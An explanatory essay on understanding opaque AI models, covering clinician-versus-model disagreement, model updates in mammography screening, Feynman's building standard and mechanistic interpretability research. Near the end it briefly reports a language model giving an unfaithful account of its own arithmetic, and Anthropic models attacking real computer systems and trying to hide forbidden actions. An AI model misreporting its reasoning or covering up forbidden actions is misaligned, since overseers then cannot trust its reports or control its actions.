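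This is a good reply where failures are frequent and people can recognise them quickly. It is weaker where one failure would be a disaster, because the first clear warning from monitoring then comes too late. People must also still decide which differences matter. A radiology department knows to test the model again when it buys a new scanner, but not when the hospital changes its curtains. People base that judgement on what they know about mammograms and what the model is likely to respond to.

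### When a doctor disagrees with a more reliable machine

A doctor may know from testing that a model is usually right and still not know what to do when its recommendation differs from hers. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this the reconciliation problem and credits Krishnan with describing it. Suppose a specialist recommends one treatment and the model recommends another. She could ask a colleague who disagreed what he had noticed and whether he had taken the patient's kidney disease into account, but she can't question the model in this way.

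Reliabilism seems to give a simple answer, which is to follow whichever of the two is more reliable. Suppose the question is whether a patient has a certain disease. The model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 85%, and their errors are independent. Among 1,000 patients:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 765 | 135 |
| **Model wrong** | 85 | 15 |

The doctor and the model disagree about 220 patients, and the model is right about 135 of them, or 61%. If the doctor always defers to the model, she will be right 900 times instead of 850. But she will give up her own correct answer for 85 patients, and she can't tell from the model's output which ones.

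She may do better if she knows when to trust herself. Suppose she feels certain about 400 patients and is right about 392 of them. If the model is still right about 90% of these patients, then when the two disagree, the model will be right about 7 times and she will be right about 39 times. Overruling it whenever she is certain would therefore raise the total from 900 to about 932, which is more than she or the model could achieve alone. She doesn't need an explanation from the model to do this, but she does need to know how reliable her own certainty is. The gain would shrink if the model tended to be wrong about the same patients she finds difficult.

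A reliabilist can accept all of this and ask how reliable the doctor and the model are *together*. Hospitals could compare always deferring to the model with letting doctors overrule it when they are certain, and keep whichever rule gives better results. This is probably the best answer to the reconciliation problem, and MASAI already tested radiologists and a model together. In *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard respond to the charge of "lethal prejudice" by defending clinicians who prefer an interpretable model to a more accurate black box. If clinicians would ignore the black box, its extra accuracy wouldn't help their patients, and a trial of the combination would show that too.

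Hatherley's more difficult objection is that "more reliable" has no single meaning. A model may beat doctors across the whole population but do worse than them in one town, in one ethnic group or among people with a particular disease. A patient belongs to all these groups at once, so it may be unclear whether to believe the model or the doctor. Philosophers know a version of this as the generality problem, a long-standing difficulty for reliabilism. Using the narrowest group doesn't solve it, because a narrower group contains fewer tested cases. In a test of a million patients, a condition that affects one in 10,000 will appear about 100 times. Even if the model makes no mistakes on those 100, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 3%.

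Hatherley also argues that it is often unclear whether a model or a doctor is more reliable, and that studies claiming the model is better have tended to exaggerate. This part of his objection will weaken if models become more reliable relative to doctors. If a model were right 99.9% of the time and a doctor 85%, the model would be right in more than 99% of their disagreements, and the doctor's certainty would rarely be enough reason to overrule it.

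### When the model changes

Developers retrain models to correct errors and keep up with distribution shift. A doctor may then enter the same facts about two similar patients, a month apart, and get different answers. Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for cases where even experts can't tell, by inspecting a model, why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. He distinguishes this from the ordinary opacity of a single version. An explanation of the current version doesn't show a doctor what has changed since she learned when to rely on the model.

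The MASAI trial, for example, used version 1.7 of the Transpara model, and version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024. Larsen and colleagues ran both versions on the same Norwegian mammograms, already knowing who had developed cancer.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for all cancers | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Examinations with the top score of 10 | 11,963 | 12,605 |
| Cancers found at screening with a score of 10 (of 737) | 642 | 689 |
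| Interval cancers with a score of 10 (of 200) | 90 | 89 |

The new version is better on average. It seems to have made almost no difference to interval cancers overall, with 90 scoring 10 under the old version and 89 under the new. But the scores of 23 interval cancers rose to 10, and those of 24 others fell below 10. Under the MASAI rule, two radiologists would have read those 24 women's mammograms with the old version and only one with the new. A second radiologist might not have helped many of them, since in 20 of these cases both original readers had seen nothing suspicious. But the new version also lowered the scores of 11 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and in three of those both readers had been at least moderately suspicious.

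Larsen and colleagues compared the size, type and appearance of the tumours and found no obvious reason why the new version gave more of them the top score. They suggest that the new version may be better at detecting asymmetries. The manufacturer had changed the model's design and added training data from more clinics, which explains why scores changed in general but not why any particular woman's score did.

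Reliabilists reply that every version should be tested. Durán includes maintenance in his definition of a reliable algorithm and treats every judgement of reliability as provisional. Larsen and colleagues show that retesting can be practical, because a screening programme that has kept its mammograms can run a new version on all of them. A programme could also run the old and new versions together for a few months and send any examination on which they differ to a second radiologist.

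Hatherley doesn't think this is enough, because people also have to adjust. Doctors learn from experience which mistakes to watch for in a model, and he cites research in which people and models together performed worse after an update until the people had learned how the new version behaved. One remedy is to measure *compatibility*, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If a score of 10 counts as the correct answer for a cancer, the new Transpara kept 98% of the old version's correct answers on cancers found at screening (631 of 642) and 73% on interval cancers (66 of 90). Developers can train for higher compatibility, but usually by giving up some of the improvement.

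People change their minds without explanation too, so objecting when a model does the same could be another double standard. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, British hospitals kept changing their rules on protective equipment for no clear reason, and staff became confused and distrustful. Hatherley replies that a doctor can ask a colleague why his advice has changed, and that one colleague's change of mind doesn't alter millions of decisions overnight.

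Updates also make the best evidence outdated. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, and by the time its final results were published in January 2026, version 2.1 had been on sale for about a year. A clinic that installs the new version is relying on a trial of the old one and on some reason to think the differences are harmless. The Norwegian comparison is a fairly good reason, but radiologists had read those mammograms years earlier without seeing either version's scores, so it can't show how they would have responded to the scores.

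## Feynman's standard: whether understanding means being able to build

Reliabilists and their critics disagree about how much people need to understand, but both need a way to tell whether anyone understands a system. One popular test comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote "What I cannot create, I do not understand" on his blackboard at the California Institute of Technology. *What Would Richard Feynman Make of AI Today?* (2026), an essay in Nautilus, applies this test to learned models. It argues that understanding something, for Feynman, meant being able to take it apart, rebuild it and know where it would break, whereas black boxes make it easy for people to accept answers they can't reconstruct.

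Companies create large learned models all the time, so the claim that nobody understands them by Feynman's standard depends on what "create" means.

### What Feynman probably meant

The sentence was still on the board when Feynman died in February 1988. The Caltech Archives hold a photograph catalogued as *Richard Feynman's blackboard at time of his death* (1988). The board also had the line *Know how to solve every problem that has been solved*, which Colosimo (2012) used as the title of a post for a McGill University library blog. It also listed topics to learn, all from physics.

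Most people who discuss Feynman's sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand" think that "create" meant re-derive. He understood a result, in this sense, if he could start from the problem and a few principles and work out the answer without looking it up. People who knew him describe him doing this constantly. In *Richard Feynman and computation* (1999), Hey recalls that Feynman didn't mind re-creating what others already knew, and doubts that he could learn a subject in any other way. The computer scientist Ed Fredkin, who tried to teach him computing in 1974, found that Feynman wanted a few hints about the problem and got angry if anyone told him the answer. Ricardo Heras's Physics Today commentary, *How to teach me physics* (2017), quotes Feynman on how he studied. He tried to understand a thing by creating it, though "not creating it one hundred percent, of course"; he would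 take a hint about the direction and work out the details himself.

This is good evidence of how Feynman learned physics, and the companion line fits it well. It is weaker evidence that he was defining understanding for everybody. He doesn't seem to have explained the sentence, and he wrote it in the first person on his own blackboard, so it may have been only advice to himself.

The idea is much older than Feynman. The Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico (1668–1744) held that the true and the made are the same, so people can fully know only what they have made. They can fully know geometry, which they invented, but not nature, which God made. A paper on engineered tissues, *A library of mammalian effector modules for synthetic morphology*, treats Feynman's sentence as a restatement of Vico. But Vico thought that making something gives the maker special knowledge of it, which Feynman's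 sentence doesn't imply, and this difference matters for learned models.

Feynman was also interested in neural networks when few scientists were. In *Feynman on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, with Updates*, Mjolsness (2022) recalls being a teaching assistant on Feynman's computing course in the mid-1980s. Feynman hoped to train a network to see and use language, with scientists setting it tasks in a careful order, as if bringing up a child. Gerald Sussman, an expert on AI based on written symbols and rules, thought the plan was naive, while Feynman thought Sussman's trouble was that he knew too much about existing research.

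Mjolsness warns that his memories are several decades old. If they are roughly right, Feynman was happy to create an intelligent machine by a method that doesn't require its makers to work out how it thinks. That makes it hard to cite him as an opponent of learned models, although Mjolsness also expects that Feynman would have been wary of how researchers select and report their results.

### What follows from the sentence

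Feynman's sentence makes being able to create something necessary for understanding it. If he couldn't create it, he didn't understand it. It does not follow that whoever creates something understands it. Bakers, for example, made bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

People easily confuse Feynman's statement, "What I cannot create, I do not understand," with its converse, that people can't create what they don't understand. *Turing pattern design principles and their robustness*, a paper on how chemicals can form spots and stripes, suggests the converse as a corollary of the statement. The converse may be true of the patterns the paper covers, which engineers want to design before they build them. As a general claim it is false, and learned models are probably the clearest counterexample. An engineer who has trained a network has met Feynman's condition in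 one sense of "create", but that doesn't show that she understands the result.

Creating a program could mean running a process that produces it, deriving it again from what one already knows, or writing an equivalent by hand. MYCIN and a large trained network compare as follows.

| Meaning of "create" | MYCIN | Large trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Run a process that produces it | Load the rules and the rule interpreter | Train it on data, as companies routinely do |
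| Re-derive it | Possible for rules whose reasons people know | Possible for the training method, but not for the weights |
| Write an equivalent by hand | Its team wrote the original by hand | Nobody has done this |

Running a process is the weakest test of understanding. *Technoscientia est Potentia?* observes that natural scientists mostly construct things to learn from them, while engineers' goal is the thing itself. A company that trains a model to sell it can reach its goal without learning why the model works.

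MYCIN and a trained network can each be re-derived only in part. A pharmacologist could work out MYCIN's tetracycline rule from the chemistry of growing bone, but nobody could derive the .8 in Rule 037, which was a specialist's judgement. A good student can derive a network's training method on a blackboard, and Mjolsness does so in a few pages. But the derivation doesn't provide the network's parameters, and he points out that these hold almost all of its information, which comes from the data.

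Under a strict version of Feynman's standard, understanding a system means being able to write an equivalent by hand. MYCIN meets this standard because people wrote all 500 of its rules. This shows that they understood the program, but not necessarily the medicine, since a typist could have entered the rules without knowing what the medical terms meant. A fair test must also exclude copying, because anyone can duplicate a network's weights. The builder should have to set the weights using only an explanation of how the network works.

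### The minimal cell

Some biologists have taken Feynman's sentence literally. The biologist Christina Agapakis writes in Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology* that it captures the "drive to make" of engineers who move into biology, although Feynman was a theorist. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States chemically synthesized a bacterium's genome and encoded the sentence in it, but they misquoted it and Caltech corrected them.

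In 2016 the team reported a cell with a smaller genome than any natural cell that can reproduce on its own. It had 473 genes, and the team did not know what 149 of them did. They had first tried to design a minimal genome mostly from what biologists knew, but that design failed to produce a living cell. So they disrupted genes to find out which ones the cell could do without, and kept the rest whether or not anyone knew what they did. After three rounds of designing, building and testing, they had a cell that grew.

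The team could print every letter of this genome, as engineers can print every weight of a network, but they didn't know what nearly a third of the genes did. They chose genes by results, keeping a gene if the cell grew poorly or died without it, just as training keeps a change to a weight if it reduces the error.

Cell builders know that this falls short of the strict test. *Build-a-Cell*, an overview by researchers in the field, describes trimming a living cell's genome as simpler than assembling a cell from chemical parts, because evolution has already tuned the system for life. Experts interviewed for *What is (synthetic) life?* said that they were copying and recombining existing forms and could not make life from scratch. Zwart (2019), in *From primal scenes to synthetic cells*, sees assembling a cell from its components as a way to find out whether biologists understand life or have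 missed something. The failed design of 2016 revealed something they had missed, because some genes that had seemed dispensable turned out to be needed for healthy growth.

### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

A few researchers have tried to pass the strict test on part of InceptionV1, a neural network that Google researchers built to recognise objects in photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of units in the network that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to curves at a different angle, and together the units cover every orientation.

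The researchers worked out how the network builds these units from simpler ones. Units in the earliest layer respond to short edges at particular angles. The next layers combine the edges into lines and rough curves, and a later layer combines those into the curve detectors. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each rough-curve unit to each curve detector, with one weight for each position in a small patch of the picture. The large positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the detector responds strongly when pieces of curve line up there.

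Chris Olah then tried to rebuild the circuit from this explanation. He wrote a short Python program that set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers of a blank network (talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, 2020). The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but the program could be short because most of the units are rotated copies of one another. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) showed artificial curves to both networks and found that the hand-built units responded much like the originals across a range of sizes and angles.

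This rebuild is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible description, because an error in the explanation would probably have produced units that didn't detect curves. But the match was only approximate. The hand-built units worked less well with varied colours and textures, and the original circuit contained many small weights whose role nobody knew. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used a newer method for separating overlapping patterns and found more curve detectors, which filled gaps in the original family. A rebuild can therefore confirm an explanation of the parts it includes without showing that the explanation is complete.

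Curve detection is also a small part of what InceptionV1 does. In his talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the model's roughly 10,000 units quite well, and said that no one understood any non-trivial neural network.

### A network that adds by turning a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a network small enough to explain completely. The network is a transformer, the type behind current language models, and its only task is modular addition, which is addition on a clock where the count returns to zero after the highest number. On a clock with seven hours numbered 0 to 6, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. The network uses 113 numbers instead of seven.

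Such a network first memorises the sums in its training data and does badly on others. Much later it suddenly starts getting new sums right, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that by then the network had learned to represent each number as a position on a circle and to add two numbers by adding their angles.

On the seven-hour clock, one hour is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are its horizontal and vertical positions on the circle.

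| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 257.1° | −0.223 | −0.975 |
| 4 | 205.7° | −0.901 | −0.434 |

Two identities from school trigonometry give the position of the combined angle using only multiplication and addition:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* = 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.222

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y* = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

The combined angle is 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of the number 2. A full turn doesn't change the cosine or sine, so the network doesn't have to subtract 7.

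To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate *c* by the cosine of the angle between *c* and the combined position. The score peaks at 1, when they coincide. The network also repeats the calculation with every angle multiplied by a fixed whole number and adds up the scores. The table uses the original and doubled angles.

| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
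| Original angles | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Doubled angles | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The repetition widens the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.6. The repetition matters more with 113 numbers, because the correct answer's neighbours would score 0.998 with the original angles alone.

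Nanda and colleagues checked this account by examining the network's weights and internal activity, and by testing the effects of removing parts of the calculation. They could then measure how much of the circle method the network had learned at each stage of training. The method had been developing gradually before the sudden improvement, while the network still relied largely on memorised sums, and test scores alone would not have shown this.

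### Writing the weights by hand

A programmer can reproduce a network's answers without knowing its method. Any programmer can write one line of code that adds two numbers on a 113-hour clock and gives the same answer as the network for every sum. Writing that line shows that the programmer understands addition, but not that they understand how the network adds. To pass the strict test, the programmer would have to set a network's weights by hand so that it adds by the same method.

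Researchers have now done this too. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), Gromov built a two-layer network in 2023 whose weights follow smooth waves. The formula for such weights fits on a blackboard. On a clock with *P* hours, a hidden unit with frequency *w* has these weights:

- from the first number *a*: cos(2π*wa*/*P* + φ₁)
- from the second number *b*: cos(2π*wb*/*P* + φ₂)
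- to the answer *c*: cos(2π*wc*/*P* + φ₁ + φ₂)

The φs are starting angles, which can differ between units. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the starting angles are random and *P* is an odd prime, the probability that the network answers correctly approaches 1 as the number of hidden units grows. The proof covers units that replace negative totals with zero, like those in the network worked by hand earlier. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) recounts a related theorem for units that square their totals. If such a network is wide enough and separates right answers from wrong ones by the largest possible margin, its weights must have this wave form. People can therefore re-derive working weights for this task as well as write them out.

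Building a network by hand also exposed a mistake about a trained one. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) constructed a network with 256 hidden units for a 97-hour clock and compared it with one that had learned the task. The trained network's input weights resembled square waves, which jump between two levels, more than smooth waves. A hand-built version with square waves was also more accurate than one with smooth waves. Smooth waves describe networks whose units square their totals well, and researchers had applied that description to a different kind of network.

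*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the explanation to multiplication on a 113-hour clock. Earlier researchers, who had analysed this case with mathematics suited to addition, thought the network used a messier method. The network turns multiplication into addition by using powers of a single number. For example, on the seven-hour clock, 4 is the fourth power of 3 and 5 is the fifth power. Adding the exponents gives 9, and the ninth power of 3 is 6 on this clock, as is 4 × 5.

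Even for addition, an explanation of one network may not fit another. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between positions) can add without using these identities.

These are also the networks whose users least need an explanation. The 113-hour clock has 12,769 possible sums, so an engineer can test them all in moments, and mathematicians understood this kind of addition long before anyone trained a network to do it. Understanding would be more useful for systems such as large language models, where nobody can test every case or knows the right method in advance.

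### What people can do without building

People regularly predict things they couldn't build. Astronomers can forecast an eclipse centuries ahead, though they can't make a moon. This counts against Feynman's sentence only if it is read literally, since astronomers can derive the moon's orbit.

Repair is a more serious problem for the standard, because it often takes much less knowledge than building or deriving. According to Nautilus, Feynman fixed radios as a teenager without circuit diagrams. In 1986, during the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, he used a glass of iced water to show that the rubber seals failed in the cold. He needed to understand only one property of one part to do this, and he couldn't have built a shuttle or re-derived its design. Similarly, when Olah's team removed a unit in InceptionV1 that detected right-facing heads and necks, the network began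 to misclassify right-facing animals, as their explanation predicted. They were able to make this change even though, by Olah's own account, nobody understood the network.

Governing a system can require even less. Terry Carney didn't have to write welfare software to rule against Robodebt's averaging, and drug regulators can withdraw a medicine they couldn't synthesise. A rule that people must be able to build whatever they oversee would disqualify most judges, inspectors and hospital managers.

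But somebody who repairs a system has to know roughly where to look. Feynman had reason to suspect the seals, and Olah's team had already identified the unit they removed. Rebuilding is more useful for finding gaps that nobody suspects, such as the genes missing from the first minimal genome or the square waves in the addition network. A team can try to rebuild a system to find such gaps without treating every failure as a reason not to use the system.

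The standard also seems too strict for large systems, because Feynman wrote "I" and one person can't build them alone. No engineer at Digital could have rewritten all 6,200 of XCON's rules, and no single person could build an airliner. A more reasonable test is whether every part of a system has somebody in a group who could rebuild it. An airliner would pass, and XCON probably came close after Digital divided its rules among specialists. A large learned model fails even this easier test, because training doesn't divide it into parts that engineers could share out, and nobody could write a replacement for most of what engineers find inside it.

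## Whether learned models can be made understandable

Since training doesn't divide a network into parts that engineers could rebuild, some researchers train models that people can read from the start. Others try to work out what the parts of an ordinary trained network do. Language models now write out reasoning before they answer, and many people who supervise them read it as if it were a trace of how the model reached its answer.

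### Models that people can read

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that people should train readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She thinks readable models are often no less accurate when the data come in a table with meaningful columns, such as age, blood pressure or number of arrests. Many of her colleagues had assumed that readable models would be less accurate.

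One of her examples predicts whether a person charged with a crime in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years. This is the whole model:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
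4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a fragment of an expert system, but no specialist wrote it. A program called CORELS found it in the data by searching for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases wrong + penalty × number of rules

With a penalty of 0.005, for instance, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than one case in 200. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so the program discards groups of lists once it can prove that none in the group would beat the best list found so far.

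Officials in the county used COMPAS, a commercial program that can draw on more than 130 facts about a person and whose maker keeps the formula secret. Rudin's list is about as accurate as COMPAS. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had also found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, while a simple formula using only age and previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. These results make the secrecy hard to defend, but they are weaker evidence that simple models are as accurate as complicated ones in general. Both figures are low, and if nothing in the data predicts arrests well, a complicated model has little chance to do better than a simple one.

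Anyone who reads the list can also see that it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record, and can object to that.

The additive model for pneumonia is readable in another way, because each fact makes its own contribution to a total. Rudin and her colleagues have developed methods that restrict the contributions to small whole numbers, so that a doctor can do the sum without a computer. One score from 2017 estimates the risk that a hospital patient whose brain waves doctors are recording will have a seizure. The patient gets one point for each of five findings, such as an earlier seizure, and two points for a sixth. The risk is roughly

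1 / (1 + *e*^−(points − 3))

which is about 5% for no points, 27% for two and 73% for four. This is the same logistic function as in the small network worked by hand earlier, but here every number that goes into it is about something a neurologist can look for.

Rudin argues that simple models can do so well because a typical table of data allows many different models that predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. People who can read a model also notice mistakes in the data, correct them and retrain it. An explanation added to a black box afterwards is less useful for this. Rudin points out that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong about the black box, because if it agreed in every case it would be the same model.

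Her argument suggests that a good readable model is likely to exist for a given table of data, but doesn't guarantee it. In the 1990s the pneumonia researchers' readable model was much less accurate than their network, and the additive model that might have matched the network didn't exist yet. A hospital or bank therefore has to train both kinds and compare them. Many decisions that people want to contest, about loans, bail or benefits, use this sort of table. If an organisation uses an opaque model for them without having tried a readable one, its staff have lost understanding that they might have been able to keep.

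The approach works poorly for images and language, because the inputs don't mean anything individually. An additive model would need a graph of how the brightness of pixel 10,431 affects the chance that a picture shows a cat, but if the cat moves slightly to the left, that pixel shows the wall behind it. A model that adds up a contribution from each word gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score.

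Rudin and her colleagues tried to get round this for images in 2019 by building a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures. It can show a user, for example, that the bird's wing resembles a wing in a training picture. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks they compared it with. But Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that slight noise or image compression could greatly change which parts the network treated as similar, even when people could barely see the difference. The user can see which two wings the network matched, but not which features made them match.

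In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small language models with nearly all the weights fixed at zero. They could then follow how a model did simple jobs, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. These models take far more computing power to train than ordinary ones of the same ability, and no readable model is nearly as capable as the best current language models.

### Neurons, features and superposition

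Researchers trying to understand learned models have to start from networks that are already trained. The obvious parts to study are the hidden units, called neurons. The curve detectors in the image network InceptionV1 were encouraging because each one had a recognisable function. But another neuron in the same network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron like this *polysemantic* because it seems to have several unrelated functions.

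The leading explanation has been *superposition*, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. Such a pattern is called a *feature*. Two neurons, for example, can hold three features:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Violins | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Bacteria | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each number in the current activity by the matching number in that concept's pattern and adds the results. If a text is about violins, the activity is −0.5 and 0.87. The check for violins gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and the checks for Texas and bacteria both give −0.5, which the network can replace with zero. All three concepts fit because they rarely occur together. A text about violins in Texas would add their two patterns, giving an activity of 0.5 and 0.87, and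 both concepts would register at only half strength.

Anyone who studied neuron 1 alone would learn little, because its value is −0.5 for both violins and bacteria. A network with thousands of neurons can hold far more patterns that barely interfere with one another, which also creates many more ways to misread a single neuron.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo this. It takes in the activity of the original network and has many more units than the original has neurons. Training makes it reproduce the activity as closely as possible while using few units at a time, by reducing

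reconstruction error + penalty × total activity of the units

In the example, it could do this with three units, one for each concept. But if texts about violins in Texas are common, adding a fourth unit for the combination reduces the penalty, because one unit at strength 1 is penalised less than two. The features researchers find therefore depend partly on the method they use.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

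*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published attempt to follow features through a commercial language model. Its subject is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

The researchers first trained a replacement for the model's neurons, similar to a sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened which others, discarded the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. The resulting diagram describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they suppressed or inserted features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

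When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, the diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model identified the state in a separate step.

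For 36 + 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. The other path found the last digit. Its features responded to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table then gave 5 as the last digit of the sum. If "near 92" means 88 to 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

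The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the tracing found no such steps. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain by imitating explanations that people had written, and learned to add through a separate process. When a physician typed HOW, MYCIN consulted a record of the rules it had applied, but Haiku had no such record.

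The traced mechanism also explained behaviour not obviously related to arithmetic. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when the model had to produce the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, and adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of that volume, 1995. When the researchers substituted the feature for adding two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998.

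One of their medical examples is close to what MYCIN did. A woman 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen. The model had to suggest one more symptom to ask about, and it suggested disturbed vision. The prompt didn't mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, but features representing it were active, and the answer depended on them. With those features suppressed, the model suggested asking about poor appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. A physician could dispute this chain of reasoning much as she could dispute Rule 037. For a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model suggested asking about chest pain, but the researchers couldn't tell whether that suggestion was based on good reasoning.

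"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method, attribution graphs, gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The paper's examples come from those successes, and even they capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. MYCIN, a rule-based expert system, could answer WHY about every question it asked, although its answer might omit the medical reasoning behind the rule.

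### Two teams change direction

Neel Nanda, who led the study of the network that adds on a clock, later ran Google DeepMind's team for this kind of research. In December 2025 the team announced that it would no longer try to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that a near-complete account of a network still seems far out of reach, but that partial understanding has already been useful.

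Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the reason. The team had spent much of 2024 making them reproduce a network's activity more accurately, then realised that it didn't know how useful any given level of accuracy was. Practical tests were more informative. The researchers had predicted that a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) would perform better on unfamiliar data if it used the features these autoencoders extract, but mostly it didn't. The features also worked badly for removing selected knowledge from a model. They were good for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal, or internal signs of whether a model has any facts about a person. The team now starts from a task on which it can measure success, and tries the simplest methods first.

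Some readers objected to this. One commented that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that researchers who insist on a plan for impact will miss discoveries of that size. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that this might be true and that some researchers should continue doing basic science, but argues that too many already prefer it.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team's main long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The change is partly a response to demand from investigators, who want to know what led Anthropic's models to attack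 real computer systems and try to cover up forbidden actions.

Both teams had strong reasons to want the original plan to work, so their decisions are good evidence that nobody will fully explain a large model soon. The decisions are weaker evidence that it can't be done, because both teams also worried about how little time they had.

### Whether networks were readable all along

Between those two announcements, in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had made the problem harder than it is, and that researchers can study neurons directly, without a second network to untangle them. Cammarata, a former pessimist, had worked on the curve detectors with Chris Olah and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

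Cammarata began with the evidence that had convinced him otherwise. The neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Olah and Cammarata had also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, and had concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to read back. Cammarata now reports that no later layer reads that combination. He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design improvements but the same size and data. In the retrained model's last layer, 99 to 100 percent of neurons are easy to interpret. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in that layer of the original model.

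His alternative explanation, which he calls recursive generalization, is that a neuron starts by responding to one thing and then comes to respond to related things. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end of this process would think the neuron responded to unrelated things.

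For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he analyzes each direction, or pole, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

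Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity to include. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to steam engines and other voyages. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. Even the remaining 2 to 4% amounts to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they set the weakest 92% of its neuron activity to zero, its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Given these descriptions, another model could distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages that made a neuron fire from random text. The researchers used the descriptions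 to produce text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word fragments. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

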